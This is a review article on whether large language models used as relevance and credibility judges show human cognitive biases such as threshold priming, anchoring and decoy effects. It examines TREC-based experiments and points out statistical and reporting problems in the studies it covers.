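# Human cognitive biases in language models that judge relevance and credibility

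## Relevance and credibility judgments, and the biases found in human judges

A relevance judgment is a label for how well a document answers a search query. A credibility judgment is a rating of how much a text or its source deserves to be believed. People have made both kinds of judgment for decades, usually for pay, and search engines depend on the results. Since 2023, large language models have done a growing share of this work. A model that labels, rates or compares texts in place of a person is called an LLM judge.

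Researchers knew long before then that human labels shift for bad reasons, such as the quality of the document a judge had just read. Whether the models' labels shift in the same way, and what to do if they do, depends first on what the human judges were doing.

### How researchers test a search system

The standard method for evaluating search systems comes from the Cranfield experiments, which Cyril Cleverdon ran in the 1960s. Researchers fix a set of documents and a set of queries, and judges label which documents answer each query. The documents, queries and labels together are called a test collection. Anyone can then run a search system on the queries, score it by how high it ranks the documents labeled relevant, and compare its score with another system's. Developers also use the labels to train new ranking systems, so a single collection can influence search software for years.

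Many of these collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST, describes the process in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Research groups run their systems on each search request, which TREC calls a topic, and send in ranked lists. The top documents from all the lists go into a pool. The person who invented the topic reads the pool and decides what is relevant, and everything outside the pool counts as probably not relevant. Judging one TREC track, or type of search task, typically takes six contractors two to four weeks.

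Many older collections have only yes-or-no labels. Modern ones tend to have four grades, shorter documents, and queries with no description of what the searcher wanted, as *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes. For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", from a 2019 TREC track, a passage gets a 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, a 1 if it seems related but does not answer it, a 2 if it contains an answer that may be unclear or mixed with other material, and a 3 if it is devoted to the question and answers it exactly. Judges have a good deal of discretion in choosing between a 2 and a 3. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the official labels for this query, with 171 passages graded 0, 59 graded 1, 130 graded 2 and 22 graded 3.

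The Cranfield method also assumes that the relevance of each document is independent of the relevance of every other. If the label on the twelfth passage depends on what the first eleven were like, the label partly reflects the arbitrary order in which the passages were judged, and that order then affects the training or scoring of systems that use the label.

### Relevant and false

A document can be relevant but wrong. *Cognitive Biases in Search* (Azzopardi, 2021), a review of experiments on how people search, gives the example query "does Aloe Vera cure cancer?" Aloe vera does not cure cancer, but many web pages promote it as a treatment. Such a page is on topic and answers the question, so a relevance judge using the scale above could fairly give it a 3, but a credibility judge should rate it near the bottom.

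Relevance and credibility are also judged against different standards. The usual standard for relevance is a trained assessor's label, which is itself an informed opinion. Credibility sometimes has a firmer standard. Azzopardi notes that many experiments on health search use questions that Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical research, have already answered. But judges do not separate relevance from credibility very well. In studies collected in Azzopardi's review, assessors rated pages from well-known sites such as Wikipedia as more relevant, although a site's reputation has no obvious bearing on whether a page is on topic.

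### Why labelling moved to language models

Researchers began using language models to judge relevance mostly because of the cost of human judges. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) describes judging as the most labour-intensive task in building a test collection. Human judges are slow and expensive, so they label only a fraction of the documents. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can bias the evaluation of a system that returns documents nobody has judged.

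Language models that could follow written grading instructions offered a way to avoid this problem. In 2023 researchers began putting a query, a document and a grading scale into a prompt and asking the model for a number. In 2024 Paul Thomas and colleagues described doing this for a major commercial search engine. In a passage that Soboroff quotes, they wrote that the model's labels had proved "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff", and were produced faster and at a fraction of the price. The same year a workshop at SIGIR, a leading academic conference on search, asked participants to reproduce TREC labels with models.

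In November 2025, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) described models as "increasingly employed" to produce relevance labels, and their January 2026 paper cites work that extends the practice beyond text to other media. So in 2026 the practice is common in research and has been in commercial use for some years, though these descriptions indicate a trend, not a market share. Some researchers, including Soboroff, outright reject replacing human judges, and researchers also disagree about how closely model labels match human ones.

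### What counts as a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, caused by something that should not matter. Because it is systematic, it differs from ordinary disagreement, which is common. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin begin *Relatively Relevant* with the old finding that assessors disagree with each other and are not always consistent with themselves. Random disagreement tends to average out over many labels, but a bias shifts labels in the same direction, so collecting more of them under the same conditions does not remove it.

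The standard has to be stated because the habits behind biases are often sensible. Search engines usually put the best pages first, for example, so clicking the top result without reading the rest can be reasonable. Azzopardi cites researchers who defend the habit for this reason.

Nearly every experiment in this field has the same design: hold the item fixed, change something that should not matter, and compare the judgments. Write *s(d, c)* for the score that document *d* receives in context *c*. The effect of swapping context A for context B is the average, over many documents, of

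*s(d, A) − s(d, B)*

If the context makes no difference, the average should be close to zero. For yes-or-no judgments, researchers can instead measure the flip rate, the share of items whose decision differs between the two contexts.

The design is simple and quite powerful, but a gap between A and B shows only that the judgments are inconsistent. To tell which judgment is wrong, researchers need an outside reference, such as expert labels or a group of judges who saw neither context. They also need to be right that the feature they changed should not affect the judgment, which is easy to accept for the order of documents but much harder to accept for the name of a publisher.

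Five biases come up often. Anchoring pulls a judgment towards a number or label seen beforehand. For example, the asking price of a house affects what buyers, even expert ones, will pay for it. A framing effect occurs when wording changes a judgment without changing the facts, as when an operation with a 90 per cent survival rate sounds safer than one with a 10 per cent death rate. Threshold priming occurs when the quality of earlier documents changes the standard applied to later ones. A teacher who has just marked five bad essays may judge the sixth more generously. The decoy effect makes one option more appealing when a similar but worse option appears beside it. A cinema can sell more large popcorns by adding a medium at almost the same price. An order effect is any change in judgment caused by the position or sequence of items, such as an interviewer favouring the first candidate of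 the day (primacy) or the last (recency).

These categories overlap. Threshold priming is a kind of order effect, and when a single earlier document causes the whole effect, it could equally be called anchoring. Azzopardi acknowledges that it is often difficult to tell which bias shaped a particular decision.

Contrast moves a judgment away from the items that came before, and assimilation moves it towards them. Suppose a passage deserves a 2 and the judge has just read several that deserve a 3. Contrast would lower the score towards 1, because the passage looks poor beside the others, while assimilation would raise it towards 3.

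### Contrast and assimilation in relevance judges

In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) found a contrast effect in relevance judgments. They had 82 participants, recruited at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, judge documents for three TREC topics. The documents appeared one at a time, and participants could not go back to change an answer. For about the first two-fifths of the documents, one group saw highly relevant ones, another saw moderately relevant ones, and the third saw irrelevant ones. All three groups then judged the same remaining documents. The group that had started with irrelevant documents scored these higher than the other two groups did, apparently because the earlier documents had lowered their threshold for relevance.

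The experiment covered only three topics. No group began with a mixture of good and bad documents, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from poor documents raising later scores and how much from good documents lowering them. Still, the design is clean because the researchers used existing labels to fix the quality of the opening documents in advance. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the same design for the first test of threshold priming in language models.

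Two years later Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, studied a shorter span, the effect of one document on the next. They sampled 400 queries from data used to train Microsoft's Bing search engine and picked three documents at random for each, two as anchors and one as the target. They hired 220 professional assessors and split them into three groups. The 81 assessors in the first group judged the targets without seeing an anchor first. Assessors in the other two groups judged an anchor and then the target. Assessors labeled documents Bad, Good or Perfect, and the majority vote of three assessors determined each document's final label.

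The most likely label for a relevant target was Good after a Good anchor and Perfect after a Perfect anchor, a pattern called assimilation. Bad anchors had the opposite effect. Assessors who had just rated a document Bad were less likely to rate the next one Bad than assessors who had seen no anchor.

The evidence for this is very strong for Good anchors, where the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far two sets of labels differ, was 80.49. It is weaker for Bad and Perfect anchors, where the statistic was 8.91 and 6.76. The p-values printed beside those two figures (0.0028 and 0.0093) also look too small. They fit a test with one degree of freedom, but the reported test has two, which would give about 0.012 and 0.034. Both corrected values are still below the customary 0.05, but by a smaller margin than the printed ones.

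A difference in study design could also favour assimilation. Shokouhi and colleagues sorted their cases by the label that assessors gave the anchor. A lenient assessor will tend to give higher labels to both the anchor and the target, which would look like the first label influencing the second even if it did not. Majority voting reduces this problem but does not remove it. Scholer and colleagues avoided it by setting the quality of the earlier documents in advance.

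Shokouhi and colleagues then studied six weeks of Bing logs, using the time people spent on a page as a measure of satisfaction. They counted a visit of 15 seconds or less as a disappointment and one of 30 seconds or more as a success. The second click on a results page was a disappointment about 44 per cent of the time when the first had been one, and about 18 per cent of the time when the first had been a success. Some of that gap must come from queries for which all the results are bad, so they also compared visits to the same page for the same query, with and without an earlier click. The times still differed, though the researchers acknowledge that impatient searchers could account for part of this.

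They did not think they had refuted the earlier experiment. On their account, a judge who reads a long run of documents on a topic forms a general expectation of how good the material is, and measures later documents against it. A single document is not enough to set that expectation, but it may lead the judge to expect the next document to be similar, and so to judge it as similar.

This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the contrast that a single Bad document produced. Neither experiment varied the length of the run to find where one effect gives way to the other, and Shokouhi and colleagues left that question open. Anyone comparing models with people therefore has no single human pattern to match, since a model would resemble the participants in one experiment if it showed contrast and those in the other if it showed assimilation.

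### Crowd workers and the cost of biased labels

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) also measured how judges' biases affect the search systems built on their labels. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned $0.03 per label for marking documents as relevant or not relevant. With a plain interface and one document per task, they matched NIST's expert labels about 80 per cent of the time. Eickhoff then altered the interface to induce one bias at a time.

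To test anchoring, Eickhoff first asked workers to guess a document's relevance from its age, its length and a meaningless random number called the "k-Index". They then saw the title and text and were invited to update their answer. Many kept their guess when they should have discarded it, and the group's accuracy was 67 per cent, against 81 per cent for workers who saw everything at once. When Eickhoff reversed the order and showed the text first, the loss disappeared, which is good evidence that the early guess caused it.

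In a test of the decoy effect, workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. When the third document had nothing in common with the other two, 12 per cent of workers picked a particular irrelevant document as the best. When the third was a similar but weaker version of that irrelevant document, 35 per cent did. A similar effect may occur outside experiments. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) reports a regression analysis of 841 search sessions, in which people were more likely to click a document with a decoy nearby and rated it as more useful.

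Two other manipulations changed the information shown around the text. Workers called 59 per cent of documents relevant when they could see the age, length and k-Index, but only 44 per cent when the interface listed those details as "unknown". Showing workers how earlier workers had voted pulled them towards the majority, even when Eickhoff had invented the votes. Real votes lowered accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent as people copied early mistakes. Azzopardi, however, cites another experiment in which true information about earlier votes made judges more accurate.

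In the main experiment, Eickhoff took 500 topic-document pairs from each of nine past TREC tasks and had three workers label every pair under each of five conditions. (The paper gives the total as 135,000 labels, but these numbers multiply to 67,500.) Eickhoff then used the labels to train LambdaMART, a standard machine-learned ranking method. The last three columns below show the quality of the resulting rankings in nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

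| Labels used for training | Match with NIST labels | Web pages | Medical articles | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST experts | – | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Crowd, plain interface | 79% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Crowd, decoy | 71% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Crowd, details missing | 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Crowd, earlier votes shown | 69% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Crowd, anchoring | 63% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
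| No training (BM25) | – | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

BM25, in the bottom row, is an old word-matching formula that needs no labels. On all three collections, it still beat the system trained on anchored labels.

Biased labels also distorted comparisons between systems. Eickhoff ranked the systems that research groups had submitted to TREC, first with NIST's labels and then with the crowd's, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was between 0.74 and 0.93 for labels from the plain interface, depending on the collection, and between 0.53 and 0.72 for anchored labels.

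Eickhoff's experiments may overstate the size of these effects, because Eickhoff designed the interfaces to induce bias. A normal labelling task wouldn't ask for a judgment on a document before showing it. Azzopardi, who reviewed thirty-five empirical papers, raises the concern for the whole field, asking whether researchers who look for biases are themselves biased towards finding them. The existence of the effects is less in doubt, because similar ones appear in ordinary labelling work. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied large-scale crowd labelling and also found anchoring, along with fatigue, a preference for whatever appears on the left, and labels that varied with the time of day and the day of the week.

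## The view that models share human biases: relevance scores and earlier documents

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may be biased because they learned from biased people. Language models train on text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using human feedback, so the models may acquire human habits of judgment. Researchers had already made this argument about social prejudices and some cognitive biases, such as the decoy effect. Chen and colleagues applied it to relevance judgments and suggested that models, like people using a search engine, may be "boundedly rational" to some extent.

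Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's term for how people decide when they lack the time, information or mental capacity to work out the best answer. The idea doesn't quite fit the argument about training, because a model could show a bias either by copying the results of human limits or by having limits of its own, such as difficulty keeping sixteen passages apart. Changing the training data might help in the first case, and shortening the prompts might help in the second. Chen and colleagues tested whether the bias existed and did not try to separate these explanations.

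### The 2024 experiment

The test material came from the Deep Learning track of TREC 2019, whose assessors had graded passages from 0 to 3. Chen and colleagues kept the ten queries that had at least 12 passages at every grade. These queries included "what is the most popular food in switzerland" and "does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia".

In each trial, Chen and colleagues randomly drew test passages with an official grade of 2. They also drew a set of passages graded 3 and a set graded 0. One prompt contained the grade-3 passages followed by the test passages. A second contained the grade-0 passages followed by the same test passages in the same order. The model had to grade every passage in the prompt and return all the scores together. The researchers ran 20 trials per query and used three batch sizes: four earlier passages with four test passages, four with eight, and eight with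 eight.

The prompt used the same four grades as the official labels. Chen and colleagues adapted its wording from UMBRELA, which *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) describes as an open-source reproduction of the prompt behind Bing's relevance labels. The model was also instructed to consider how trustworthy each passage was, so the scores partly reflect credibility as well as relevance. That can't explain a difference in scores between the two prompts, because both had the same instructions.

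The models were GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4 model from OpenAI, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The measure was the difference between two mean scores for the same test passages:

*gap = mean score after poor passages − mean score after good passages*

A positive gap is contrast, the pattern that Scholer and colleagues found in people in 2013, and a negative gap is assimilation.

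For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", with four earlier passages and four test passages, GPT-4 gave the test passages an average score of 1.738 when they followed irrelevant passages and 0.875 when they followed excellent ones, a gap of 0.863. Each average covers 80 scores, from 20 trials of four passages. This is a large change on a 0-to-3 scale for passages whose text was identical. The other models shifted in the same direction on this query, with gaps of 0.838 for GPT-3.5, 0.600 for the smaller Llama model and 0.513 for the larger one.

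The next table shows the published results averaged over all ten queries. Its last two columns give the number of queries with a statistically significant gap (p below 0.05) in each direction.

| Model | Passages before + after | Mean after good | Mean after poor | Gap | Queries with contrast | Queries with assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 + 4 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 0.49 | 8 | 0 |
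| GPT-3.5 | 4 + 8 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 0.38 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 + 8 | 1.30 | 1.86 | 0.56 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4 model | 4 + 4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 0.59 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4 model | 4 + 8 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 0.50 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4 model | 8 + 8 | 1.29 | 2.06 | 0.77 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 + 4 | 1.68 | 2.07 | 0.39 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 + 8 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 + 8 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 0.13 | 4 | 0 |
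| Llama 2 70B | 4 + 4 | 1.65 | 2.04 | 0.39 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 + 8 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 + 8 | 1.75 | 1.70 | −0.05 | 2 | 5 |

The contrast is large for the two OpenAI models and appears on nearly every query. For the Llama models, it is clear in the smallest batches but shrinks as the batches grow. The claim in the paper's abstract that the pattern held "regardless of the combination and model used" is too strong.

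The query "medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation" was an exception in the smallest batches. No model gave significantly higher scores after poor passages, and the GPT-4 model gave slightly lower ones, 1.206 against 1.369. Chen and colleagues do not explain why. In the largest batches, however, the GPT-4 model and both Llama models did show contrast on this query.

The larger Llama's results in the largest batches were inconsistent, so it would be wrong to say that its bias reversed. The average gap was negative but only −0.05 (p = 0.049), and its direction varied by query. The model scored passages about Legionella 2.325 after good passages and 1.906 after poor ones, but for a query about the daily life of Thai people, the scores were 0.506 and 0.938. Five queries showed assimilation, two showed contrast and three showed neither.

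The p-values need some caution too. The results by query include 120 of them, so a few would fall below 0.05 by chance. The trials also reuse passages. The query about Swiss food had only 25 passages with a grade of 2, so in the largest batches each appeared about six times in the 20 trials. These problems undermine the borderline results, including the larger Llama's −0.05. They matter much less for the OpenAI models, whose gaps are large and consistent across queries.

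### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment never had the model grade the test passages without earlier ones, so it shows that the two sets of earlier passages had different effects, but not which set moved the scores. If the GPT-4 model would have given the flea passages about 1.7 with nothing before them, the excellent passages lowered the scores. If it would have given them about 0.9, the irrelevant passages raised the scores. A score in between would mean that both sets had an effect.

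The official grade of 2 can't stand in for the missing baseline, because the GPT-4 model often disagreed with the assessors for reasons unrelated to the earlier passages. The fact that 1.738 is closer to 2 therefore doesn't show that the good passages caused the distortion. On the query "lps laws definition", the model gave passages with an official grade of 2 an average of 0.538 after poor passages and 0.156 after good ones, both far below the official grade. On the Legionella query, its averages were 2.488 after poor passages and 1.862 after good ones, one above the official grade and one below.

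The missing baseline matters in practice because search systems return their best results first, and a developer might well put them into a prompt in that order. If good passages lower later scores, later results would be graded too low, but if only poor passages have an effect, this order would do little harm. The experiment also used extreme batches, in which every earlier passage was either excellent or irrelevant. Ordinary batches are mixed, so the shifts in scores are probably smaller. Because the test passages always came last, the design cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of sharing a prompt with other passages.

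The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between prompts. Chen and colleagues tested no human judges and took their human baseline from the 2013 experiment. People in that experiment judged different documents on different topics, one at a time, without seeing what came next, whereas the models received the whole batch at once. So it makes sense to compare the direction of the two effects, but not their size.

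Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger Llama's higher scores after good passages may resemble the anchoring that Shokouhi and colleagues found in human assessors, though they say this needs testing. The explanation is possible, but people have shown shifts in both directions, so almost any shift in a model's scores would support the view that models share human biases. A better test would give people and models the same batches and predict beforehand when scores should shift in each direction.

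It is also not entirely clear which model produced the largest effects. The paper calls it GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o in others, and its description of the method names "gpt-4" but links to the documentation for GPT-4o. These are different models, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which one to use.

### Tests on later models

No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, and is by some of the same researchers. It used the same design with 49 queries from TREC 2021 and 2022, and added test passages with an official grade of 1. But the study tested whether giving a model a personality reduced the bias, and it used GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, which were already old.

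That paper reports how often each personality did better than the default, but not the size or direction of the default gap. It also measures priming as an absolute difference, so contrast and assimilation would look the same, and even random variation would produce a positive number. The results can't show whether the 2024 pattern held on the new queries.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues from the same year, in which both the order and the choice of surrounding documents changed relevance labels. This supports the general claim that scores depend on context, which is different from the claim that good documents lower the scores of later ones.

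Evidence about direction in newer models comes from other kinds of judgment. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals, all in one prompt, and repeated this 200 times with the proposals in random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those right after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns. The effect is again contrast, though much milder than in the 2024 experiment.

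Every prompt contained the same 30 proposals, so once a strong one has appeared, the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. This accounts for part of Gemini's 6.4-point gap, possibly up to about 3.4 points. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that corrects for this by giving each proposal its own level of quality. For all three language models, accepting one proposal still made the model less likely to accept the next.

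Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, come closest to making up for the missing baseline. They showed models three similar past cases, then asked them to decide refund and claim requests under written policies. They chose close calls, which were requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. When the past cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved 33.1 per cent of requests shown with cases that deserved approval, and 59.2 per cent of the same requests shown with cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna's approval rates differed by 21 points in the same direction.

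In another run, Yao and colleagues included a condition in which DeepSeek looked for past cases and found none. Compared with that condition, cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 22.3 points. Cases that deserved denial raised it by 6.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.2 to 15.2, so they may have had no effect. Most of the difference between the two kinds of case therefore came from the good ones. The same could be true of good passages in relevance judgments, but judging refund requests is a different task, and settling the question would take a relevance experiment that includes the missing condition, one with no earlier passages.

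Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests. The gap was about as large for requests they would approve as for those they would deny, so the effect was not just a correction of overly generous decisions.

Yao and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction. Good facts in earlier cases made a request look worse, but changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve", with the facts left alone, raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 points. Both effects could have been present in the 2024 experiment, because a model grading a batch normally writes its scores for the earlier passages before it reaches the later ones. A high score for an excellent passage could raise the next score, while the passage itself lowers it. If the balance between these effects varies from model to model, that might explain why the larger Llama was so inconsistent, though this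 is speculation.

It would also help explain a weaker result from the same paper. When DeepSeek had itself decided three clear-cut cases earlier in the conversation, it approved the next request 9.4 percentage points less often if those cases were approvable than if they were deniable. The interval ran from −26.8 to 5.4, so there may be no effect. This set-up is more like grading a batch than anything else Yao and colleagues tried.

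The widest test of newer models is harder to interpret. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments of computer code, online comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after a conversation whose earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or balanced. In 15.3 per cent of comparisons, the model's most common answer after a conversation differed from its most common answer to the item alone.

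The direction of the change is unclear. After mostly "no" answers, the average shift was −0.113. Under the paper's formula, this means the models answered "no" less often, which is contrast, but the paper's text describes it as a push towards "no", which is assimilation. A separate check of the probabilities behind GPT-4.1 Nano's answers fits the formula better, since "yes" became more likely after both kinds of one-sided conversation. Balanced conversations produced a shift almost as large, −0.101, so having any earlier items in the conversation seems to matter. A repeat of the 2024 experiment would therefore need a condition with a mixed set of earlier passages and another with none.

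### Whether the bias comes from human text

Even if newer models do show contrast in relevance judgments, that would not show that they inherited it from people, because two judges can make the same mistake for different reasons. To test inheritance, researchers have to look at how the models were trained.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether a range of cognitive biases come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, or from instruction tuning, the shorter stage that teaches it to follow requests. The researchers swapped instruction datasets between models and checked whether the biases followed the dataset or stayed with the pretrained model. The biases mostly stayed with the pretrained model, and models with the same pretraining had similar patterns of bias even after different instruction tuning.

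This supports one part of Chen and colleagues' argument. If biases come from people, they seem to enter mainly through the pretraining text and less through later tuning. But pretraining also teaches a model to use everything earlier in a prompt to predict what comes next. That could make one passage's score depend on another even if the people who wrote the training text had judged every item fairly. Swapping instruction datasets cannot separate these two possibilities. Researchers would have to change the pretraining text, for example by removing passages in which people rate one thing after another, and see whether the contrast weakened.

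## The same view tested on credibility: misinformation beside a worse article

Chen and colleagues tested models on relevance and took their human baseline from an older experiment with different documents. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) gave people and models the same task, to test whether an article containing medical misinformation looks more credible when a more obviously false article appears beside it. If models have learned human habits of judgment, people and models should respond to the worse article in similar ways.

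Liu and He called this a decoy effect, a term from research on consumer choice. Their experiment differs from that research in ways that matter for the results.

### Decoys in consumer choice

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two attributes, such as price and quality. The target was better than the competitor on one attribute and worse on the other. For example, the target might be a beer that cost 80 cents less than the competitor but scored 20 points lower on quality. The decoy was no better than the target on either attribute and worse on at least one, but still better than the competitor on one, such as a beer with the target's low price and even lower quality.

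Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one made the target more popular. In one comparison, 44 per cent of students chose a particular car when there was no decoy and 66 per cent chose it when there was one. This breaks a rule called regularity, which most mathematical models of choice assume. If option *x* belongs to a set *A*, and *A* is part of a larger set *B*, then

*Pr(x chosen from A) ≥ Pr(x chosen from B)*

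Adding options should never make an existing option more popular. The decoy effect was weaker when 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56 per cent with a decoy and 53 per cent without one. Huber and colleagues thought many students had repeated their earlier answers.

One proposed explanation of the decoy effect came from research on ratings. If two beers differ by 20 points in quality and a decoy stretches the range to 30, the target's 20-point disadvantage may look smaller.

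### The COVID-19 experiment

Liu and He used three topics in COVID-19 treatment: ACE inhibitors and ARBs, which treat high blood pressure; the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine; and monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that can bind to the virus. Each topic had four search queries, each leading to a page of results.

In the treatment group, the results included a target article containing misinformation, a correct article, and a decoy whose misinformation was easier to spot. In the control group, a random article took the decoy's place. The random articles were often credible but had little to do with the query. The outcome was the change in the target's credibility rating:

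*shift = mean rating beside the decoy − mean rating beside the random article*

Liu and He counted a decoy effect only when the shift was positive and statistically significant.

The human arm had 540 valid participants in 12 conditions. Each participant could choose which articles to open and gave at least 12 ratings. The model arm used nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all from 2024 or earlier, and ran each prompt 45 times. In the session version, one prompt contained all four queries on a topic, so the model had the earlier results in context when it rated the later ones. In the separate version, each query had its own prompt, which still contained both the decoy and the target, so only the earlier queries and their results were removed.

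### Two models with unusable figures

The published results for two Claude models appear to contain copying errors. In the session results, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B have the same mean and standard deviation in 11 of 12 cases. The session results for Claude 3 Sonnet match those for Llama 3 70B with separate prompts in all 12 cases. Two different models would almost never match this often to two decimal places.

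The t-values, which measure each shift against the random variation in the ratings, suggest that the figures belong to Llama. They agree with the means in the Llama rows but not with those in the Claude rows. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the t-values indicate that the target's rating rose on all three topics, but the printed means fell on two. The t-values may come from the correct data, but readers can't check this or work out the size of the shifts.

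As of January 2026, the preprint had not been revised since it was posted in November 2024, so the table below leaves out both models. It gives the shifts for the other seven, calculated from the published means. A dagger marks a significant shift (p below 0.05).

| Model | ACE/ARB, session | ACE/ARB, separate | Hydroxychloroquine, session | Hydroxychloroquine, separate | Antibodies, session | Antibodies, separate |
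|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.26† | +0.15 | +0.60† | +0.54† | −0.21† | −0.38† |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.63† | +0.56† | −0.10 | −0.34† |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.15 | −0.18† | +0.46† | +0.52† | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.09 | −0.42† | +0.26† | −0.69† | +0.24† | −0.49† |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.19† | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.51† | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | +0.49† | +0.08 | +0.39† | +0.15 | +0.33† | +0.28† |
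| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.47† | +0.11 | +0.51† | −0.13 | +0.37† | +0.49† |

### What the models did

GPT-4o's ratings are the best evidence for a decoy effect. With the earlier queries in context, its average rating of the misinformation rose from 3.02 to 3.51 on the blood-pressure medicines, from 2.88 to 3.27 on hydroxychloroquine and from 3.29 to 3.62 on monoclonal antibodies, although the text of the articles was identical. These increases are moderate, given that the highest rating any model gave was 5.

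The other models were less consistent. Of the 21 session comparisons in the table, 12 show a significant rise, three show a significant fall and six show neither. The worse article lowered GPT-4o mini's credibility rating of the misinformation about antibodies from 4.04 to 3.53, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating of the misinformation about blood-pressure medicines from 2.75 to 2.28.

The results also depend heavily on the topic. Averaged over the seven models, the session shift was 0.40 for hydroxychloroquine, 0.11 for the blood-pressure medicines and 0.00 for antibodies. Half of the significant rises were on hydroxychloroquine. Three topics are too few to tell which one is typical.

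With separate prompts, the same seven models produced five significant rises and six significant falls. Liu and He concluded that earlier context amplifies the decoy effect, and suggested limiting that context. They also found that ratings of the first results page in a session were very similar to ratings of the same page in its own prompt. This is consistent with their conclusion, because the first page has no earlier context.

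GPT-3.5 accounts for much of the drop in the average shift, though, because all three of its shifts went from positive to negative. Without it, the average drops only from 0.16 in sessions to 0.10 with separate prompts. Separating the queries barely changed the Llama models' large shifts on hydroxychloroquine.

For GPT-4o on hydroxychloroquine, the shift was larger in sessions than with separate prompts because the control rating dropped more. With separate prompts, GPT-4o rated the misinformation 3.29 beside the random article and 3.44 beside the decoy. In sessions, it gave 2.88 and 3.27. The added context made the misinformation look less credible in both groups, but the drop was smaller beside the decoy.

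Earlier ratings may change how a model uses a rating scale even when no decoy is involved. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, rate from −50 to +50 how they felt about gaining or losing various sums of money. When each sum had its own prompt, the ratings changed less and less as the sums grew. When the models could see their own previous ratings, the ratings followed the sums more closely, and when one prompt contained all the sums, the relation was almost a straight line. The experiment did not test credibility, but it suggests that the difference between Liu and He's session and separate results could partly reflect how models use the rating scale.

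### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Liu and He reported that larger and more recent models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, were better at telling correct information from misinformation but also more prone to the decoy effect. Since the session figures for Claude 3 Sonnet are unusable, the claim depends mostly on GPT-4o.

The two Llama 3 models provide the cleanest test of size, because they belong to the same generation and Meta published their sizes. The model with 8 billion parameters had an average session shift of 0.22 and two significant rises, while the one with 70 billion had an average shift of 0.20 and one significant rise. The newer Llama 3.1 had a slightly smaller average shift of 0.16.

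OpenAI's models don't show a clear trend either. The average shift was 0.20 for the much older GPT-3.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o, and −0.13 for GPT-4o mini, which came out slightly later than GPT-4o. GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o mini, so that pair fits the claim about size but not the claim about newer models.

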